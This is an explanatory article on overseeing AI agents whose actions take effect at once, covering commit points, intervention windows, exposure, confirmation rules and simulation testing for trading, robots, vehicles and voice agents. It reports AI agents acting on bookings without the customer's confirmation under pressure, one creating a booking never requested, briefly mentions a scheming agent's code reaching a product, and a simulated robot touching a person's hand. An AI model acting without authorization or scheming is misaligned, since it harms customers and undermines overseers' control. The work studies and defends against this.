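# Overseeing AI agents whose actions take effect at once

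## Why some tasks cannot be reviewed before they take effect

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages, placing orders or moving machinery. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to other software. Overseeing an agent means being able to notice a bad action and either prevent it or limit its harm. The most familiar method is review, in which a person checks what the agent has prepared before it takes effect. Much office work and most programming allow this. Review isn't possible for a telephone conversation, a trade on an exchange, the acceptance of an offer or the movement of a robot arm, because the action takes effect more or less as the agent produces it.

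### Draft stages and commit points

When an agent drafts an email to a customer, an employee can read it before it is sent and correct a figure or delete the whole thing without the customer knowing. This is a draft stage, a period when the agent's intended action exists in full and someone can inspect or change it before it has any effect. The draft stage ends at the commit point, which for an email is the moment of sending. After that, nobody can withdraw the action without loss or inconvenience to someone.

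Computer code has a good draft stage, because programmers usually keep new code apart from the working product until a reviewer agrees to merge it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) relies on this separation to answer the objection that a scheming agent's code could reach a product before the agent is detected and taken down. The paper argues that nothing the agent writes can run anywhere that matters until it has passed review, so a slow check only delays the work. If the scheming is discovered after a merge, the paper proposes a quarantine, in which the developer traces everything the agent has contributed since the last clean point and removes it from every build.

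In a live task, an agent commits to an action at the same moment it produces it, or nearly so. A caller hears a phone agent's sentence while the agent is still speaking. An order to buy shares at the best available price fills almost at once, and someone else then holds the other side of the trade. Accepting an offer can create a contract. Once a robot arm has swung into a shelf, it is too late for a reviewer to approve or reject the movement.

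### Approval and supervision

People can control an agent by approving each action before it happens, or they can supervise it by watching it act and stepping in when something goes wrong. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, the company's programming agent Claude Code asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

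Many users shift on their own from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But a bad edit to a file usually stays as it is until someone undoes it, so a programmer who steps in a minute late has often lost only a minute of work. The figures are therefore weak evidence about supervising tasks where a minute's delay matters more.

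*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The user confirms actions with real-world consequences, the user must actively watch while the agent works on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declines some high-risk operations.

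"Human in the loop", the usual term for human involvement in an agent's work, can also describe arrangements that give the person no control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it notification, not control, when an agent takes an irreversible action and asks afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise holds that a person is not a meaningful control if they have the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that mattered. *StepSafe* (2026), which tests programs that watch agents and interrupt them, applies the same rule in its scoring. A monitor that intervenes after the last preventable action gets no credit for prevention, though it may help with diagnosis.

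### The timing condition

The time available for stepping in is the intervention window, which runs from the first detectable sign of a bad action to the moment its harm is done. Supervision can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to work < intervention window.

All three terms matter. A supervisor who spots the problem at once but has to telephone a manager may act too late, and so may a supervisor with full authority whose stop button works slowly. The stop must also leave the system in a safe state, one it can enter and remain in without causing further harm, such as a parked vehicle or a closed trading position. Cutting the power to a car's computer on a motorway would be quick but would not leave the car in a safe state.

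Engineers worked with this inequality long before language models existed. In chemical plants and refineries, the available time is called the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, an entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety system has to be fast enough in the worst case. Gould (2025), of the engineering company Fluor, describes the calculation plant designers use to prove that an automatic function will bring the system to a safe state before failure conditions arrive.

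The safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, has a close equivalent called the fault tolerant time interval. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts it to networks of connected devices and splits the available time into an interval for detecting the fault and an interval for reacting to it, both of which must end before the fault tolerant interval does. It includes no separate term for deciding because the reactions it covers are automatic, but that term is needed when a person is in charge.

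Industrial safety practice allows a human operator to serve as a safeguard. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats the operator as one part of a chain that also includes a sensor, an alarm and the equipment the operator uses to respond. The guidance classes the chain as low integrity if it reduces risk by a factor of no more than ten. A plant that claims a larger reduction must treat the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, the category that also covers automatic shutdowns. The deployer of an AI agent who names a human supervisor as the safeguard could expect the same questions about what alerts the supervisor, how long the response takes and what the response operates.

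Measuring the window is harder than writing the inequality. *StepSafe* treats the end as fixed, because the irreversible action marks it, and the start as subjective, because people disagree about when the evidence became sufficient. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports the reverse for cars: engineers can record definitively when a fault occurred, but they judge subjectively when the hazardous event began. A deployer should probably expect either end to be hard to measure, and plan with the shortest window that seems plausible.

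### Exposure

When the timing condition fails, some harm gets through, and the next thing to know is how much. Exposure is the most harm an agent can do before someone or something stops it. Roughly,

exposure = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

In a hypothetical case, an agent that buys advertising starts to spend $200 a second on worthless space. Its supervisor notices after 20 seconds, takes 10 seconds to judge that this is an error, and presses a stop button that takes effect 5 seconds later. Over those 35 seconds, the agent wastes $7,000.

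Changing one number at a time shows how much each safeguard reduces the exposure. An automatic rule that removes the 10 seconds of judgement brings it down to 5,000 dollars. An alarm that goes off after 5 seconds, with the same supervisor, brings it down to 4,000. A spending cap that nobody can lift in the moment limits the loss to 1,000 dollars if it is set at that amount. The agent would reach the cap after 5 seconds, well before the supervisor noticed anything.

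The formula is only an estimate. It assumes a constant rate, which suits a stream of small purchases but fits poorly when a single action, such as one disastrous sentence or one oversized order, does all its damage at once. The exposure is then at least the size of the worst single action, however fast the stop. Harm can also keep growing after the stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that once other people or systems have acted on a harmful output, stopping its source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place. For a related reason, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks will work where agents take consequential, irreversible actions.

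### Four kinds of live task

Trading, robots and vehicles, voice calls and negotiation all leave little time to review an action before it takes effect, but they differ in speed, what people can undo and who gets hurt. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Domain | Time from action to effect | Reversibility | Who bears the harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Milliseconds to seconds, for an order that executes at once | An opposite trade closes the position, at whatever price the market then offers | The account's owner; other traders if the orders are large |
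| Robots and vehicles | Tenths of a second | Repair is possible for some property damage, not for a serious injury | People nearby, including passengers |
| Voice calls | Under a second for each phrase | The agent can correct itself, but the listener has heard the first version and may act on it | The listener; then the firm that answers for the agent |
| Negotiation | Seconds to days between offers; acceptance commits at once | Withdrawal needs the other side's consent, or costs money or reputation | The person or firm the agent represents |

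The time available to correct a vehicle's error can be very short. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes a car whose vision system processes ten images a second and fails to perceive an object ahead. If a monitor takes too long to catch the error and brake, even full braking can't prevent a collision. At 30 metres a second, an ordinary motorway speed, the car travels three metres for each image in which the system misses the object.

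The last column affects how much risk a deployer may reasonably accept. A firm that lets an agent trade or bargain with the firm's own money can decide how much it is prepared to lose. It is not free to make that kind of decision about a pedestrian's safety, or about a caller who gets wrong advice about a medicine.

### A matter of degree

Most tasks have some kind of draft stage. A trader can place a buy order below the market price and cancel it at any time before someone takes it. A voice agent normally has at least some of its words as text before the sound begins. A robot's controller computes a path before the motors turn, and a negotiator can often take a night to consider an offer. Review is possible only if the draft lasts long enough for the reviewer to judge it. Three tenths of a second is too short for a human but may be enough for a program that looks for forbidden words or oversized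 orders.

Whether an action can be reviewed beforehand is separate from whether it can be reversed. An email to a customer is easy to review as a draft, even though it is irreversible once sent. Traders have almost no chance to review a trade in draft, but they can often reverse a mistaken one for a modest loss. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents running on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, giving a customer email as its example. That figure does not show how common it is for tasks to take effect before anyone can review them. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, nearly half of which came from software engineering, and a count of actions does not measure how the harm is spread among them.

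*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends two safeguards for irreversible actions: confirmation prompts before high-impact steps and an undo function where feasible. This is sound advice for an email, but a live task leaves little time for a prompt, and undoing an action may be impossible or cost money.

### The limits of a human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to say openly that people will not be able to approve everything agents do. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum on 30 June that firms probably cannot count on having a human in the loop for every action an agent takes (*Agents of change*, 2026). She said the Bank's rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. She also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails comparable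 to circuit breakers, which halt trading. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

Breeden was mostly describing what is coming. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, and shoppers' agents mostly made recommendations while people carried out the payments. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October supports her. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had agents in use, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. Automated communication with customers was more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including those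 with plans, though some of it is presumably written and so has a draft that could be reviewed. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It warned that wide use could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond.

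A live task can make prior approval impossible even when a dozen people are watching a single agent. The argument against a human in every loop is often about volume instead. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Zach Maybury, technology chief of the betting platform DraftKings, whose systems deal with trillions of transactions: "I can't insert humans into those loops." More reviewers, or programs that review on their behalf, would at least reduce that problem, but they don't help with something an agent has already said to a caller.

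### What takes the place of prior review

Firms at roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025 were already looking for substitutes for prior review. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of AI systems (Bank of England, 2026).

Before the agent can hurt anyone, the deployer first identifies any actions that can still wait, perhaps an unusually large order or one clause of a contract, and adds a draft stage for them. The deployer then tests the agent in simulation, an artificial copy of the task where its actions have no real effects. Next, in shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs and the deployer records what it would do, while a person or another system acts.

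Before the agent goes live, the deployer sets hard limits that block any action exceeding them. Neither the agent nor its operator can override these limits in the moment. They define the operating envelope, the range of actions, amounts, speeds and conditions within which the agent may act without asking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that safeguards of this type can prevent a hazardous action without anyone first detecting a specific danger, so they do not depend on someone responding within the intervention window.

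Once the agent is live, its behaviour is checked by a run-time monitor, a separate program that can block, correct or stop it. A human supervisor may also be ready to take over. Both are of little use unless the agent is interruptible, meaning that someone can stop it promptly mid-task without the agent resisting or the stop itself causing harm. If the agent's record is good, the deployer expands, in stages, what it is allowed to do. Mistakes that still get through need repair, by refund, correction or whatever other remedy is possible.

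Researchers disagree about whether oversight should focus on the period before, during or after an agent's action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that close monitoring during the action defeats the autonomy that makes an agent worth having, so effective supervision moves to instructions beforehand and inspection afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for judging agents in real time, because testing cannot cover every sequence of actions and reviewing outputs misses errors. In a live task, inspection afterwards comes too late to protect the person already harmed, which strengthens the case for real-time checks. But those checks have to meet the timing condition, and a human supervisor usually cannot do so when the window is a fraction of a second. Oversight then has to rely on preparation, hard limits and automatic monitors.

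## Separating the part that can wait from the part that cannot

Most live tasks include some steps that can wait, and ordinary review still works for those. A phone agent has to speak without delay, but the payment it arranges may be able to wait an hour. A trading agent can spend minutes choosing a trade that fills in milliseconds.

### The commitment inventory

To find those parts, the deployer lists every commitment in the task and marks the commit point of each, then asks whether the act could happen later, happen on a condition, or be done by someone other than the agent. For example, an order can sit in a queue for a minute. A negotiator can make a deal subject to a manager's approval. A human recruiter can decide whom to hire after an agent has held the interview.

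The agent's software supplies part of the list. An agent acts outside the conversation by calling tools, which are functions that look up a record or issue a payment, for example. Developers usually know which tools only read data and which ones change it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) used existing labels for this distinction to automatically generate controls for an airline's customer-service agent. A list of tools doesn't include speech, so the deployer has to add the sentences that commit the firm, such as a promise, a statement about eligibility that the caller will rely on, or the disclosure of someone's address.

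A single action may contain several commitments. A warehouse robot fetching a box commits to a path with every movement, but it commits to a particular box only when it grips one. A person could confirm the choice of box while the robot is still driving to the shelf.

### An interview now, a decision later

One way to split a task is to let the agent hold the conversation and leave the resulting decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this in real job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 67,056 eligible applications. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. In the other 13,396 cases, the applicant could choose.

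The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to the agent, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human interviewer. Applicants in the agent group were also more likely to start the job (6.62% against 5.63%) and to be in it a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. The agent broke down in 7% of its interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an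 AI.

Because a recruiter made the decision in every group, the experiment compares interviewers. It does not measure how many of the agent's mistakes the recruiters caught, or what would have happened without them. A later decision also cannot repair the conversation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent interview may still contain irrelevant questions or overstep what the applicant agreed to, and by the time a recruiter hears such a question on a recording, the applicant has already answered it. Jabarian considers current voice AI best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from his business school, Chicago Booth.

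The arrangement also shortened the wait for an interview but lengthened the wait for a decision. Among applicants who interviewed remotely and went on to start a job, the median time from first interview contact to a decision was 6.69 days with the agent and 2.58 days with a human interviewer. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the agent instead of 19, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when they had not conducted the interview themselves.

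### A yes before the change

Other commitments can wait only as long as it takes the other person to answer. In a read-back, the agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks the other person to confirm it. A typical example is the retail policy in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, which requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges an order. Under the scoring rules of *EVA-Bench* (2026), another voice benchmark, the agent must pause for confirmation after it has looked things up and before it makes any change that is irreversible or has financial consequences.

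When customers are impatient, agents do not always follow a rule to wait for confirmation. Sikaroudi ran 50 airline tasks from a text-based benchmark, with a language model playing the customer. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the customer replied with a line such as "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." An agent built on gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, went ahead without a yes in 13 of the 50 tasks, and one built on Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. In one task, the gpt-4.1 agent created a booking the customer had never asked for. When customers were cooperative, the Haiku agent waited for a yes every time. Neither model is among the strongest now available, and stronger ones may resist the pressure better.

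Sikaroudi withheld every function that alters a booking until the customer's latest message contained a yes. Agents under this control made no unconfirmed changes, but that result was guaranteed because the control and the scoring used the same test for a yes. The control also caused no significant loss of completed tasks. The Haiku agent passed 105 of 128 runs with it and 112 without it. In most of the runs that only the ordinary agent passed, the controlled agent ended up transferring an impatient customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences telling the agent to explain that it needed a clear yes and to ask again. With those instructions and gpt-4.1, the controlled agent passed 22 tasks and the ordinary agent passed 20, though the change of model makes it hard to tell how much the instructions helped.

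### Broadcast delay and speed bumps

Broadcasters have delayed live programmes since the 1950s. A radio phone-in may run about seven seconds behind the studio so that someone can press a button and cut an obscenity before listeners hear it. This works because the audience doesn't reply. A seven-second delay before every reply would ruin a telephone call, so the method suits an agent that reads out announcements or commentary better than one that converses.

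A long delay doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. In February 2026, the BBC showed the BAFTA film awards two hours after the ceremony and still broadcast a racial slur shouted by a campaigner with Tourette's, according to RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast*. The production team caught and removed the same word when it came up again within ten minutes, according to TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards*. Staff were unsure whether the first slur was audible on the recording, and the programme stayed on the BBC's streaming service until the next morning.

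Some stock exchanges use far shorter delays, called speed bumps. They protect market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell at stated prices. When the price moves elsewhere, fast traders rush to accept a market maker's outdated offer before the firm can change it. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds so that outdated prices can be updated first, and Eurex in Germany introduced delays of 1 or 3 milliseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, some 700 times as long as IEX's delay, so only another program can use the time a speed bump provides.

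Most exchanges with a speed bump delay only the orders that accept someone else's offer, so market makers can post and withdraw offers at full speed. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) found that, in a laboratory market, one-sided delays like these reduced traders' investment in speed by 20%, while a delay for everyone had no effect. Evidence from a real market is also fairly favourable. Markets Media reports that the economist Edwin Hu found lower trading costs in a study of IEX.

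The deployer of a trading agent can borrow the one-sided design. Orders that open a position can wait for a check, but cancellations and orders that close a position should usually go straight through, because delaying them prolongs a risk the firm is trying to shed.

### Work prepared early and released late

An agent can lose less time to a wait by working during it. Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation*, the documentation for a commercial voice-agent service, describes how this works in conversation. When the speech recogniser is moderately confident that the caller has finished, the language model starts preparing a reply. Once the recogniser is confident, the service plays the reply. If the caller keeps talking, the service discards the reply unheard. Telnyx, a telecommunications company, puts the saving at about 150 milliseconds in median response time when the reply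 is started early (*Eager end-of-turn enabled by default for Deepgram Flux STT*, 2026).

Deepgram's service always holds audio until it confirms that the user's turn has ended. It used to send every function call as soon as the model produced it, as Deepgram explains in *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed*, but developers can now make a function wait too by turning on a setting called "defer_until_eot" for it. Deepgram still runs functions early by default because most of them only read data. Its example of the danger is a function that hangs up. The caller says "that's all I need", the function runs, and the caller then asks to speak to a person. The service marks the function as cancelled, but the call has already ended. Cancelling would also come too late for a card charge that had reached the payment system.

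Callers often change their requests while speaking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tests voice agents that use tools, therefore includes recordings of people who abandon a request or correct a detail mid-sentence.

Deepgram uses "confirmation" to mean only that the caller has stopped speaking. The service can also treat a turn as finished after a fixed time, however unsure the recogniser is, and then run the functions on hold. If an action needs the caller's agreement, the agent still needs to read it back to them first.

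### A refund call, act by act

Suppose a customer phones a shop about an $80 kettle that arrived broken, and an AI agent answers. The call consists of eight acts.

| Act | Commit point | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Greet the caller and ask about the problem | When the caller hears it | No |
| Check the caller's identity | When the agent opens the account | Only for an automatic check |
| Look up the order | None, since nothing changes | No need; the agent can do it early |
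| Tell the caller whether the kettle qualifies for a refund | When the caller hears it | No |
| Read back the amount and ask for a yes | When the caller hears it | No, but the wording can be conditional |
| Issue the refund | When the payment system accepts it | Yes, for a person |
| Email a written confirmation | When the email goes out | Yes, for a person |
| Hang up | When the line drops | Only until the caller has clearly finished |

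The refund and the email can wait for a person's approval while the call continues. Once the caller has said yes, the agent sends the refund request to an approver, then explains how to return the kettle. If the approval arrives within a minute, the agent can tell the caller before the call ends. Otherwise it gives a time by which the shop will write. This works only if the agent has said "I'll request the refund" and not "I've refunded you".

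*Concordat* includes a refund agent built in this order. The agent must verify the caller's identity before it proposes an amount. It can request approval, but only a person can grant it. The software also rejects a modified version of the agent that could issue the refund without these steps, such as through an instant-refund function.

Lookups can also leave a silence. *Voice Agents* (2026) reports that one real-time model took 6.89 seconds per task on *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, even though the benchmark's artificial databases returned results instantly. Real databases would add to the wait. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) fills the gap with a sentence written in advance for each tool, long enough to cover the expected delay. This filler must not commit the firm to anything. "Let me check that order" is harmless, but "I'm just refunding that now" promises a refund before anyone has approved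 one.

Most of what cannot wait is speech. If the agent wrongly tells the caller that the kettle qualifies for a refund, holding the refund saves the shop's money but still leaves it with a disappointed customer and perhaps a promise to honour. The shop therefore also needs an automatic check on the agent's text before the agent speaks it.

### The price of waiting and the empty yes

Waiting for approval can lose money or opportunities even when the review finds nothing wrong. If a trader takes 30 seconds to approve an order for 10,000 shares and the price rises by 20 cents in the meantime, the firm pays $2,000 more or misses the trade. If an offer expires while the approver is at lunch, the firm loses it. In the setting Jabarian and Henkel studied, applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so a slow decision can lose a good candidate.

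It makes sense to hold only the commitments whose possible harm justifies the wait. The shop might let refunds of up to $100 through automatically and send larger ones to a person. An approver who gets fewer requests is also less likely to stop reading them, as users of Anthropic's programming agent did. A Citigroup trader likewise clicked through warnings about a mistaken order. Customers tire of questions too. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes agents that ask customers to confirm actions they have already approved, and adds a control that prompts the agents to proceed.

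Sikaroudi points out that a program looking for the word "yes" would accept "yes, but not that one", and recommends a structured confirmation such as a button. On a telephone, the caller could press a key or repeat the amount instead.

Even a clear yes from the caller protects the shop only against misunderstanding, since someone making a false claim will confirm it too. The shop needs a separate check to protect its own interests, which it can partly automate. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes a guard that compares each proposed change with the customer and order records the agent has already retrieved, and blocks the change if they conflict, for instance because the refund method is not allowed.

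An agent can skip a confirmation and still get the right result. In Sikaroudi's first pressure test with Haiku, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent had acted without confirmation, because the booking ended up as intended. A deployer therefore has to check the order of events in the transcripts as well as the outcomes. The deployer also needs to test the human approvers, perhaps with an occasional refund request that is plainly wrong. If they approve most of those requests, the hold is adding delay without reducing the exposure.

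## Rehearsing the agent in simulation

An agent on a call can wait for a person to approve a refund, but it can't wait for approval before telling the caller whether a kettle qualifies for one. For actions like this, the deployer can at least use simulation to find out beforehand how the agent tends to behave.

### What a simulator consists of

A simulator needs a model of the world, a model of the people in it and a rule for scoring the agent. It should also include fault injection, which means breaking things on purpose to see how the agent copes.

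| Domain | World | Other people | Faults to inject | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Roads, weather, sensor signals | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | A blinded camera, a late signal | Collisions and serious injuries |
| Robots | Objects and how they move | People who reach into the workspace | A slipping gripper, a frozen image | Tasks completed, contact with people |
| Voice calls | Customer records, the phone line | Callers | A dropped line, a database that doesn't answer | Correct records, no false promises |
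| Trading | Orders, prices, news | Other traders | An outdated price, a duplicated order | Losses, broken limits, effect on the price |

A rehearsal of a live task usually has to be closed loop, meaning that the agent's choices change what it meets next. If the agent's car brakes early in a driving simulation, the simulated driver behind it must react. A replayed recording is open loop, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. Testing a trading agent on last year's prices has the same weakness, since its orders can't change those prices.

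A simulator that is easier than reality can give engineers false confidence, while one that is harder can make them waste time on faults that exist only in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem in driving. Only 61 of them reported more than one kind of measure, such as how closely the simulated sensor signals matched real ones and whether the car then drove the same way. The review warns that making a simulator more realistic does not by itself show that a car which passes in simulation would also pass on the road.

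### Vehicles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, tests how its driving system responds when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light or stepping out from behind a van. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Engineers collect scenarios from crash records, recordings of near-crashes, the company's own test drives and a systematic list of possible encounters. Most scenarios start as sensor recordings from a closed track, where staff act out a safe version. The engineers can then change the other road user's position or speed to make a crash harder to avoid. If a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generate the sensor data artificially.

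The score compares Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. The model's reaction time is based on data from real drivers. The model also gets credit for the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, whereas a real driver would have to pick one. Waymo's software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar scenarios, so that good results with cars can't make up for bad ones with cyclists. Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its software met this standard on more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups.

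Waymo also checks the simulator against reality. Before each new driverless service, it repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins and the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. This guards against false confidence, but a simulator that exaggerated every danger would also pass. And because a test car can safely hit only soft targets, the check leaves out crashes with other vehicles, which were the danger in 52% of the scenarios.

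These tests don't cover sensor failures, which Waymo handles through hazard analysis and separate hardware tests. Waymo did repeat the whole set in simulated light fog.

Other drivers are harder to simulate than fog. When one of Waymo's test drivers takes over from the software, engineers want to know what would have happened if the driver had not. The recording is not a reliable guide, because everyone nearby reacted to what the test driver did. In the simulations described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), if the simulated car would cross another vehicle's recorded path, a model of human reactions controls the other vehicle and makes it brake or swerve after a realistic delay. According to the paper, this is feasible for the few seconds after a takeover, but modelling people's behaviour over long periods is much harder.

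Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes with its software in place of one of the drivers. It reconstructed 72 crashes from the area near Phoenix where it then operated, according to Axios' *Waymo study* (2021). Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for instance by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. Avoiding a crash is harder for the driver who has to respond. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) found that in 16 conflicts where Waymo's software took that role, it removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the attentive-driver model. Sixteen conflicts is a small sample, and Waymo ran all of these studies itself.

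### Robots

Robot developers have long used physics engines, programs that calculate how objects move when something pushes, grips or drops them. Someone has to create or collect a digital version of each object, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate accurately. A newer method uses a video world model, a program trained on recordings to generate the images that would follow a given movement.

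In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this by adapting the company's Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot. The robot's control program, called a policy, receives generated images of four camera views and chooses a movement, and Veo then generates the next images. People watched the resulting eight-second videos and marked each as a success or failure. In a comparison with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

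The researchers also changed the scene by adding a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, where 1 means that the points lie on a straight line. This is encouraging but rests on very few points. Correlation also does not measure whether the two sets of rates are equal, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

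The same simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The researchers rebuilt such scenes with props, and the real robot behaved unsafely too. Finding such failures may be more valuable to a deployer than the ranking, because one confirmed failure is reason enough to add a limit. However, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the simulation, and contact with small objects was hard to simulate.

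Several 2026 papers report close agreement between simulated and real results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the two for six policies, each with the same 90 sessions. Its simulator received the first image and the policy's sequence of movements, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies did have to respond to generated images, and their ranking closely matched a leaderboard of real trials. The comparison took the equivalent of 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The match improved with more trials.

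Other results show errors in the more dangerous direction, where the simulator overstates how well the robot performs. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, but policies scored slightly higher in the simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes video models that show a completed task after the robot has failed to grip the object. The paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but this was measured against a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

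These simulators are already useful for choosing between policies, but they are less reliable for predicting how often a policy will fail, especially a new kind of policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

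### Voice calls

A simulated caller is typically a language model with a written brief and an artificial voice. The brief gives it a temperament, a goal (such as a refund for a kettle) and some facts to reveal only if the agent asks. The simulator can add traffic noise, a poor line or an interruption. After the call, a program compares the shop's records with what they should contain. The transcript needs a separate check, because a false promise doesn't show up in the records.

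The brief written for a simulated customer can determine the test result. In Sikaroudi's airline tests, the Haiku agent skipped confirmations only when the simulated customer was impatient, so a deployer who had written only polite customers would have missed the problem.

Simulated and real calls are harder to compare than simulated and real robots, because nobody can put the same caller through the same call twice. A deployer can still compare the two sets of calls as groups. If a fifth of real callers interrupt the agent and hardly any simulated ones do, the simulated callers' briefs need changing. The deployer can then check whether the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups.

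### Markets

A simulated market needs rules for trading as well as traders. In Lopez-Lira (2025), *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, language models submit orders to an order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell. A matching program pairs compatible orders and updates the price, and shares pay dividends. Written instructions assign the models roles such as value investor, momentum trader (who follows price trends) and market maker.

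The models followed these instructions even when doing so lost them money. This makes a simulated market easy to control, but its traders are only as varied as their instructions. The models are too slow to trade in real time, so they trade in rounds. This removes part of the difficulty of a live task, since prices don't change while the agent is processing. Waymo's simulator handles the equivalent problem by giving each part of the driving software a delay near the top of the range the company measures on real vehicles.

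In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building its own simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The three institutions want to see how the models interpret information and allocate money, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS announced the project in June and lists it as ongoing, with no results so far. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from laboratory games that people have also played.

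### Simulated people are too regular

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment known for producing price bubbles among human traders. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 rounds, a share pays either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. The average payment is 0.7, so a share is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14. Traders also receive 14 for each share at the end, so they have no good reason to pay much more than that.

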